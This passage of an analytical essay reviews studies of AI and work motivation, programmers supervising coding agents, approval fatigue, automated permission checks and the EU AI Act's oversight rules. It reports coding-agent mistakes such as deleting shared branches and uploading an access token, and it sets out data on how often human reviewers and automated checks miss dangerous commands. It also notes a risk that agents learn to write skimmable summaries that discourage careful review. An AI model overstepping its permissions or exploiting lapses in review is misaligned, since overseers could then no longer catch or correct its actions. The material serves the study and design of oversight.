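People in the experiments were bored by going back to doing the work themselves, so the results don't show that supervising AI is boring. If it were, people should have been most bored while they had the AI and less bored afterwards. They also didn't spend hours checking a machine's output, as Mackworth's watchers and Uber's test driver had to.

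Gülen adds that people who switched the other way, from working alone to working with AI, also felt less in control and less motivated. If motivation falls whichever way people switch, the switch itself may be part of the cause.

### Why going back might be dull

Wu's team explained their results to managers in the Harvard Business Review. They argue that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, and that these are often what makes it stimulating. For example, a manager who has to think about what an employee did well is more absorbed than one who edits an AI-written paragraph about it.

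This is a plausible reason for finding the AI-assisted task dull, but it doesn't explain why people found the second task dull, which still had all its demanding parts. The team's other suggestion, that people notice the contrast between the two tasks, explains that better. Someone who has just had an email written for her in seconds may find it tedious to compose the next one from a blank page.

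Under Kurzban's theory, the contrast arises because the first task has shown her a much easier way of writing that she can't use for the second, so every minute of effort now seems less worthwhile. Westgate and Wilson would look instead at whether she still saw any point in writing something a machine could have written. An experimenter could test these explanations against each other by telling some people, before the second task, why it needs a human author. That would restore the point of the work but leave the easier method just as tempting.

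The rise in people's sense of control is harder to explain. In Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model, as in much of the research on motivation, autonomy makes work more motivating, but here people felt more in control and less motivated. Perhaps they valued control less than being spared the effort.

### What the 11 and 20 per cent refer to

Articles about these experiments usually say that motivation fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent. Both figures are the average change, across the studies, in people's ratings between a task done with AI and a different task done without it. They don't mean that 20 per cent of people became bored, or that using AI is 20 per cent more boring than not using it. Braun attributes the ratings to "employees", but the participants rated set tasks in an online experiment, not their jobs.

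Like Hackman and Oldham's job scores, the percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. A rise of 20 per cent could also come about in two very different ways, as some invented boredom ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show.

| Group | First task | Second task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | None |
| AI, then alone: the AI leaves people more bored | 2.5 | 3.0 | +20% |
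| AI, then alone: the AI makes the first task less boring | 2.1 | 2.5 | +19% |

In the second row, using AI has made the next task more boring. In the third, AI users find the next task exactly as boring as everyone else does, but AI has made their first task more enjoyable. An employer should worry about the second row and be pleased by the third, but she can't tell from the 20 per cent figure alone which one describes her staff.

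Wu's team warn that a lack of motivation can lead over time to disengagement and even burnout. That may be right, but two consecutive tasks are too few to test it. Someone who switches between using ChatGPT and writing alone thirty times a week might get used to the contrast or come to dread the solo work.

### Other experiments with writers and illustrators

There seems to be no published direct replication of Wu's study. Other researchers have studied the AI-assisted task itself, which is closer to an overseer's work, and some of their results are less favourable to AI than Wu's.

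*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* describes an experiment in which 225 university students did a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it performed better but had a worse experience. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares several ways of dividing creative work between a person and an AI. All of these arrangements could save time, but people who played only a passive part in the early creative stage could be less satisfied and produce worse work. Being left out of that stage may harm good writers more than weak ones.

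This gives some support to Wolfram's division between goals and execution. A writer still directs the work if she decides what the story is about and lets the AI fill in the scenes, but not if she receives a finished outline and tidies it up, even though she may spend as long at the keyboard.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found that AI helps professional illustrators improve a picture faster at first but makes further effort much less rewarding. Many of the illustrators chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. This can happen if illustrators stop working once another hour would add too little to the picture's quality, because with AI they may reach that point while the picture is still worse than the one they would have made without it.

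| Hours worked | Quality without AI | Added by the last hour | Quality with AI | Added by the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 77 | 7 |
| 3 | 75 | 15 | 83 | 6 |
| 4 | 85 | 10 | 88 | 5 |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 92 | 4 |

With the AI, she makes a better picture in any given number of hours. But without it she works for four hours and delivers a picture worth 85 points, and with it she stops after one hour at 70. She needn't be bored or tired to do this, because by her own reckoning saving three hours is worth losing 15 points, though her client may disagree. Despite the word "motivation" in the paper's title, this is a sensible saving of effort, and making the work more interesting would help only if it made the extra hours feel less burdensome.

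If people save effort in this way, paying them for quality should make them try harder. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) had 360 participants, mostly students, write about 150 words each, with or without ChatGPT. One group earned more for every point that independent raters gave them, a second competed for a larger reward, and a third could win a fixed prize in a lottery regardless of quality. The payment scheme had little effect on the quality of the writing or on how people used the AI. However, the task took only about fifteen minutes, so being careless could not save much time.

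Atzori and colleagues also recorded every request people made to ChatGPT. People who had access but never used it did no better than people without access. Scores rose with the number of requests up to about eight and then declined. The participants chose how many requests to make, so keener writers may have made more. Still, the pattern suggests that people get more from the AI when they work with it than when they accept its first answer.

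By contrast, *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links employees' collaboration with AI to greater engagement, through confidence in their own creativity and a sense that their work is meaningful. This link is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide, because people who are already engaged may be the first to take up a new tool.

*Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025) is a registered trial that avoids some of these problems. The researchers plan to have 900 people design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another person, then choose between a similar creative task and a repetitive one. By varying the length of the repetitive task, they can measure how much tedium people will accept to avoid another creative task. This is more informative than a rating, and including human partners helps show whether any loss of interest comes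 from AI or just from sharing the work. The trial won't test Wu's main finding, because nobody does a comparable first task alone. The registration lists no results yet.

### Which tasks AI might take over

Whether AI makes office work duller also depends on which tasks people hand over. If they hand over the tedious ones, their days should become more interesting, even if they find it slightly disappointing each time they return to working without AI.

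In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked how workers feel about the tasks that AI is most likely to affect. They took task descriptions from a US Department of Labor database and kept the tasks that people mainly do on a computer, with exceptions for some occupations, such as nursing and teaching. They recruited 202 workers who knew the tasks well from their own jobs. For each of 171 tasks, the workers rated 33 statements or questions from 1 to 5. These covered, for example, whether the task was pointless or bureaucratic, called for new ideas, gave them freedom in how to do it, made them happy or helped them build relationships.

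To cover more of the economy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks. They measured each task's exposure to AI with an index that estimates how far inventors have patented AI technology relevant to it. They counted tasks in the top quarter of the index as likely to be exposed.

The researchers compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 that were unlikely to be exposed, adjusting for differences between occupations and sectors. Seven of the 33 ratings showed a statistically significant difference of at least a tenth of a point. Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the other tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. The ratings for pointlessness were not among the seven, so the exposed tasks were not noticeably more like busywork.

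One of the examples is an art director "formulating basic layout design". If an AI produces the layouts, the art director is left to choose among them and correct them, which may be the less enjoyable part of the job. Another example is a marketing specialist who edits the AI's campaign drafts more than she starts from her own ideas.

The main weakness is that most of the ratings came from GPT-4o. The researchers found that its ratings differed from the workers' by about 1.1 points on average, while the workers' ratings differed from one another's by about 1 point. They also found that adding GPT-4o's ratings to the workers' improved agreement between raters by 0.108, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, agreement still improved by 0.079. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend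 on which task each GPT-4o rating was for.

Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o's ratings may reflect common assumptions about which kinds of work are creative or fun. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the workers' ratings, they confirmed six of the seven differences, all except the one in creativity. The claim that AI threatens creative tasks in particular therefore depends on the model's ratings, while the workers' ratings also support the claims about happiness and freedom.

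Even those claims are about tasks that AI could affect. A patent shows that somebody thought a technology was worth protecting, and the workers rated the tasks as they are now, not as they would be if an AI did part of them. An accountant who enjoys building a financial model might enjoy it more if an AI found her mistakes.

Earlier studies that Ranjit and colleagues review found that workers are more willing to hand repetitive digital work to AI and prefer to keep tasks that involve judgement, coordination or dealing with people. This is consistent with their own result, because workers may want AI to take the tedious tasks while inventors and software firms build it for the interesting ones. Ranjit and colleagues note that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks it is used for. A clerk who wants AI to format her spreadsheets may therefore find that her firm has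 bought software to take over the supplier negotiations she enjoys.

Most of the remedies they propose leave the beginning of a task to the person. A worker might have to write down two or three key ideas before the AI drafts anything, or mark the stages she wants to do herself. This resembles asking a recruiter for her own judgement before she sees the AI's, but the aim here is to keep the worker interested rather than to make her more accurate. The researchers present these remedies as ideas to test.

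### What workers say about enjoyment

In surveys, many people who use AI at work say they like it. The largest recent example is BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), in which the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 11,749 people in white-collar jobs across 14 markets. Among those who used AI at least several times a week, 67 per cent said they enjoyed their work more since adopting it, and 41 per cent reported more mental strain. (A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers is often quoted for the opposite result, that materials scientists became less satisfied, but MIT disowned the paper in 2025 and nobody should rely on it.)

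Enjoyment had risen for 77 per cent of leaders, 65 per cent of managers and 57 per cent of "frontline" employees, BCG's term for office staff who manage nobody. Each rank made up about a third of the sample, so leaders count for far more in the overall average than they would in a real firm. In a workforce with 5 per cent leaders, 15 per cent managers and 80 per cent frontline staff, the same answers would give an average of about 59 per cent.

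That is still a majority, but it leaves out people who tried AI, disliked it and stopped using it regularly. Regular users, like Münsterberg's bulb wrapper after twelve years, are partly those who kept going because the work suits them. They also had to remember how much they had enjoyed their jobs before they used AI.

Two thirds of BCG's respondents said that AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work, and 52 per cent said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output. Asked whether their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI, 47 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed.

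The firm's press release, BCG (2026), describes that 47 per cent as spending "more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself", which is a much stronger claim. A clerk whose use of AI has risen from one hour a week to five could truthfully agree that her role has shifted while still doing most of the work herself. Nobody recorded how people spent their time, and "directing AI" could mean anything from setting goals for several agents to rewording a request to ChatGPT. About half of the respondents had only a limited understanding of what an AI agent is.

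BCG has a commercial interest in the survey's results because it sells advice on reorganising companies around AI. It concludes that chief executives should redesign work from end to end, not just buy more tools. At companies that were redesigning their work or inventing new products with AI, 68 per cent of people said they enjoyed their work more, compared with 48 per cent at companies that had only introduced the tools. But companies that attempt a redesign may also be richer, better managed or more generous with training, any of which could make their staff happier.

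BCG also says that a "honeymoon" with AI fades. Among people who had used AI regularly for less than six months, those who felt more mental load were especially likely to say they enjoyed their work more. Among people with more than a year's experience, a clear company strategy mattered more. This fits the theory that overly easy work bores people, since the newcomers seem to have liked being challenged. But BCG compared different people at one point in time, and a difference in what goes with enjoyment doesn't show that enjoyment falls.

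BCG's results also do not show that people like supervising AI. Among frontline staff who use AI regularly, 42 per cent said it saved them at least a full working day each week. They may enjoy their jobs more because of the time saved, despite the hours they spend correcting its drafts. BCG asked the same people about reviewing and enjoyment, so it could check whether those who review more report enjoying their jobs less.

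## Programmers supervising coding agents

When an office worker asks a chatbot for a draft, the draft has no effect until she uses it. A coding agent can edit files, install software, delete data and send code to other computers as it works, so a programmer has to supervise its actions as well as the finished code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, made while the company's engineers were using it. The agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. When another user told it to "cancel my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

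### How a coding agent works through a task

Suppose a programmer wants to add discount codes to an online shop. The agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses the next action. The programmer can enter at five points:

1. Before the agent starts, she sets limits, such as standing instructions and a list of commands it may never run.
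2. The agent reads the shop's code and proposes a plan, which she accepts or sends back.
3. The agent edits files and runs commands. Depending on her settings, it stops before some of these actions and waits for her approval.
4. She can watch it work and interrupt.
5. The agent runs some tests and reports that it has finished, and she reviews the new code.

A programmer directs a coding agent when she sets its limits and agrees on the plan. She is in the loop when she responds to an approval prompt, and on the loop when she lets the agent run and watches it. At the final review she can still reject the code, but it is too late to prevent anything the agent has already done, such as deleting a database.

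Coding agents have been taking more actions between human inputs. Anthropic (2025) analysed its employees' use of Claude Code and found that the longest run of actions without human input in a session averaged about 10 actions in February 2025 and about 21 in August.

### What developers do at each point

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most had at least seven years' experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

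These developers did most of their supervising at the beginning and end of a task. Some spent a long time writing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, though others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later, and make a different one. Another sometimes gave up explaining and wrote the crucial lines of code by hand for the agent to build on.

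The developers rarely watched the agent. Most never looked at its reasoning as it worked, and the few who did only glanced at it. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had to keep looking at the clock, a developer can do something else in the meantime. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers handed over small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

Developers may have become more likely to watch their agents since then. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers a year later, and 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, though some may have described an occasional glance as watching.

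The final review varied most. One developer read every line, because colleagues would rely on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. In between, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
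- They trusted the agent when it used tools or languages they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can check everything an agent does. The first three look like sensible ways to save effort, as long as the plan and the tests are good. But if the agent wrote the tests, the tests and the code may reflect the same misunderstanding. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar language is harder to defend as a way to save effort, because the developer couldn't check the code properly even if she wanted to. One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit".

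Several developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Asking the agent to fix a problem could mean reading everything again, since the agent might have changed other things too.

### Enjoyment lost and gained

Most developers who use agents say they like it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 72 per cent said agents made coding more enjoyable and 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at an average of 5.11 out of 6. One said it was like discovering computers all over again. But as in BCG's survey, people who tried the tools and gave them up are probably missing from these results.

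Part of the pleasure seems to come from getting rid of dull work. Participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) all agreed that AI helps with monotonous tasks (an average of 4.50 out of 5), but were much less sure that it made them feel more fulfilled (2.91). In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, 53 of whom were also interviewed, respondents said that 44 per cent of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. One engineer was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was.

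Some people in the same interviews had lost something they loved. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era". Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling" and preferred to put on some music and write the code. A third had expected to feel "scared or bored" by now but was excited to be getting so much more done, and had realised that they had always enjoyed the results rather than writing code. Anthropic concludes that people's reactions depend on which part of the job they found meaningful. Its employees may have played down their complaints, though, because their employer was asking about its own product and the interviews were not anonymous.

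Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* describes Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux who took up software because she wanted to build things. Agents have let her start a company on her own, but she now puts more effort into coordinating them and less into the engineering problem. She finds them more demanding to manage than people.

Other developers also find supervision demanding. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding parts were understanding code they hadn't written, keeping track of changes, and not knowing whether the result was correct and complete. Half of the developers reported both this strain and a lighter workload. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction (correlation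 of 0.34).

Unlike the Predator pilot who watched a house for twelve hours, the developers have too much to follow. According to Westgate and Wilson's theory, a task that is too hard to follow can also bore people. But a correlation can't show which factor influences the other, and someone who already dislikes working with agents may find every part of it more tiring.

### Approving one command after another

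Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running most commands or changing files. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". In an early count, users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent and reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents.

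The 97 per cent approval rate for commands is consistent with careful review. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9 per cent. The contrast with plans looks like stronger evidence of inattention, because the same kind of user seems to think about plans but click through commands.

But a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a programmer objects to 3 per cent of an agent's decisions, whether she reviews them one at a time or together. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions, the chance that she objects to none of them is 0.97 to the power of 16, or about 61 per cent. She will therefore reject about 39 per cent of such plans and 3 per cent of single commands, even though she reviews both with the same care. The number 16 is invented, but it is a plausible size for a plan.

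The contrast may have other causes. Sending back a plan wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started, and it is the normal way to ask for an improvement. Refusing a command interrupts a half-finished task. A plan also shows whether the agent has understood the request, which is developers' main worry. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked why they stepped in, 65 per cent said because the agent had misunderstood or was heading the wrong way, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. People who have an agent write a plan first may also be more careful, or have harder tasks.

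Plans may also be more interesting than commands, as Wolfram's division between goals and execution would suggest. An experimenter could test whether people read plans more carefully by hiding the same bad step, such as deleting a customer table, in a plan for some people and in a command for others, then counting how many in each group notice.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have decided in advance not to review commands, rather than approving them out of habit. That may be sensible on a spare computer but reckless on a company's live systems.

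In the survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the figure was 70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason may be that developers who give their agents more freedom run into more of these problems, since hearing about them is unlikely to make people careless.

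### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow an action.

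The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands the check missed, so whatever made those commands hard for the software to catch may have made them hard for people too.

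Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but the relative fall is much steeper than in Mackworth's clock test.

Testers missed 83 per cent of the dangerous commands when they had hardly begun, and 95 per cent later. Approval fatigue can explain at most that increase, so rest breaks alone would leave most of the problem in place.

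The study has several limits. Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits if customers let its agent run longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, so they had little reason to read the prompts, by the same rule used for the clerk checking invoices. Developers guarding their own work might do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the command appeared after a set time, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts would tend to be the ones who clicked fastest.

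Nobody asked the testers whether they were bored. Boredom or tiredness could have made them worse over time. They may also have learned to expect harmless commands, as a person reasonably would after approving fifty of them. Giving different groups a rest, a more interesting task or a warning after fifty prompts would have helped to separate these explanations.

A reviewer also has to let safe commands through, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent for stopping dangerous ones. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the automated check blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, most of them presumably harmless. But it missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, a more realistic result than the 11 per cent it missed in the tester study.

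Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This supports the tester study with evidence from people working on their own projects. However, users chose which mode to use, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

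### Code that looked fine

Unlike a dangerous command, a mistake in finished code may not be visible to someone reading it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

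One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would see a balance of $50 rather than zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that they had met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

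They hadn't just clicked through. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they did some checking beyond what the study required. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where it went wrong:

| Stage | Tasks that got this far |
|---|---|
| Any extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
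| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without going through these stages, bringing the total to 28. The biggest loss came from checks too general to find anything, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants misread evidence that was on the screen.

When a programmer runs extra tests and still misses the defect, lack of skill is a better explanation than boredom. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that people learn to supervise programming by programming, which is a problem if agents do most of it. Engineers at Anthropic worry about this too, and some deliberately solve problems without Claude to maintain their skills,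 much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

Saving effort also played a part. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and weren't worth more effort. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

Between the rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. Afterwards they did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were fine, began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but practice might have too, and the two effects can't be separated because everyone received the feedback.

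A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 per cent) in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled it. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

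### Why more requests can mean less safety

If people check requests less well the more they receive, a cautious company can make its agent more dangerous by having it ask for approval too often. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a session and four of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. Suppose also that the programmer catches 17 per cent of the dangerous commands among her first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, roughly as the testers did.

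If the agent asks about every command, each session has one dangerous command among the first 50 requests and three later. Over 100 sessions, the programmer catches 100 × 0.17 + 300 × 0.05 = 32 of the 400 dangerous commands. Suppose instead that software picks out the 40 riskiest-looking commands and the agent asks only about those.

| What the agent asks about | Requests per session | Dangerous commands she sees, per 100 sessions | She catches |
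|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 400 | 32 |
| The riskiest 40, including three of the four dangerous ones | 40 | 300 | 51 |
| The riskiest 40, including one of the four dangerous ones | 40 | 100 | 17 |

With a good filter, the programmer catches more dangerous commands than she would if asked about every command, and she answers a fifth as many requests. She catches fewer with a bad filter because most of the dangerous commands never reach her. A filter needs to pick out nearly half of the dangerous commands to do better than asking her about everything. If she didn't get worse over time, she would catch 68 dangerous commands when asked about everything, more than with either filter.

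The good filter may help more than this. It raises the share of her requests that are dangerous from 1 in 50 to 3 in 40, and the cases of airport screeners and recruiters both suggest that people look harder when there is more to find.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026), an independent researcher, explores the same trade-off with a computer model. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that an AI had scored for risk, varying how many went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds her capacity. Each further request makes her 2 percentage points less reliable, until she catches only 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, she falls to 20 per cent at the 65th request.

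| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, withholding about a third of the actions from the reviewer was safer than sending all of them. Sending fewer than the safest share let more dangerous actions past the filter, and sending more tired the reviewer.

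Turan acknowledges that this follows from assuming reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is far more generous than the 17 per cent in Anthropic's study. The actions Turan chose were difficult, and two thirds of them needed approval or should never run. In ordinary work nearly all commands are harmless, so a good filter could probably leave out far more than a third of them.

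### Redesigning approval or automating it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that companies should design agents around the people who oversee them. They write that developers currently judge agents by speed and completed tasks, and leave users to keep track of commands, reasoning and results that arrive faster than they can read them. Long use of AI also weakens the skills users need to judge it.

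Mitchell and colleagues add that the harm could reinforce itself. Companies train AI systems partly on people's approval, and a tired person tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. Agents trained on such approvals might produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage careful reading. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed the whole cycle.

Their remedies include:

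- letting the agent act alone within set limits, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement
- showing the changes from a finished piece of work together, instead of one at a time
- adding friction at important moments, for example by having the person record her own view first or say what would change her mind
- planting known errors in the agent's work, and giving the person a break or more training if she misses them
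- limiting the length of sessions, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly work without AI
- giving the review to somebody who doesn't benefit from approving the work

Research on airport screening and cockpit monitoring gives some support to planting errors and to periods of manual work. But the paper only argues for its remedies and doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that measuring how well someone reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

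Anthropic chose to replace most human approvals with an automated check. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used the check by default, and in October the company announced it would extend this to most Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

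The best argument for the check is how it compares with what people actually do. Careful review of every command might be safer, and Anthropic admits that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews that way. But few people seem to, and a quarter of interactive sessions already start with no permission checks. Making each approval take more effort could lead more people to turn approvals off. In the tester study, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so an agent could attempt almost eight times as many before the check let through as many as people did.

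Mitchell and colleagues could reply that Anthropic compared its check with a badly designed form of human review. A person who is poor at spotting one bad command among dozens may be good at judging three important decisions when given the facts. The plans that users reject are weak evidence for this, as the arithmetic above shows. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake that a person might not make. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes knows whether she meant it to overwrite the shared history of the code, so a short question to her could settle what the check has to infer.

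The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to stop when its instructions were ambiguous.

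Whether people will make the remaining decisions well is still disputed. If the automated check handles everything else for weeks, a programmer may know little about what the agent has been doing when she gets her first important request in a month. A fair trial would give all developers the same automated check on their own projects, randomly assign half of them to the redesigned review as well, and plant errors to measure what they catch. The developers should also report how bored they were.

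## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

A programmer who approves her agent's commands without reading them is usually breaking no law. But the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, will soon require organisations in the European Union to assign people to oversee AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or unemployment benefit. This oversight will do little good if those people stop paying attention.

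The oversight rules cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some qualify because of their use, such as identifying people by their faces, ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others qualify because they are a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent assessment. A coding agent that adds discount codes to an online shop would normally fall outside both groups.

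In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, an AI that recommends whether a case handler should grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, but one that summarises medical reports for her is exempt, partly because she must still review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. However, a good summary makes people less likely to read the original. If she stops reading the reports, the AI will influence her decisions much as a high-risk system would, without the same legal safeguards.

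None of the oversight rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They won't cover a system on the market by then unless its design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

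### What the overseer must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online copy of the provision, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
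- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The Act calls excessive reliance "automation bias", and is unusual among laws in naming a psychological weakness of the people it depends on. But it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. A developer might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, although urging watchers to pay attention didn't help in some vigilance experiments. A regulator could reply that a warning doesn't make oversight effective if overseers ignore it.

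The Act divides the work of oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider might supply an override button and recommend that a second person check every refusal.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months in most cases. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities. The deployer may otherwise organise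 its own resources as it chooses to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

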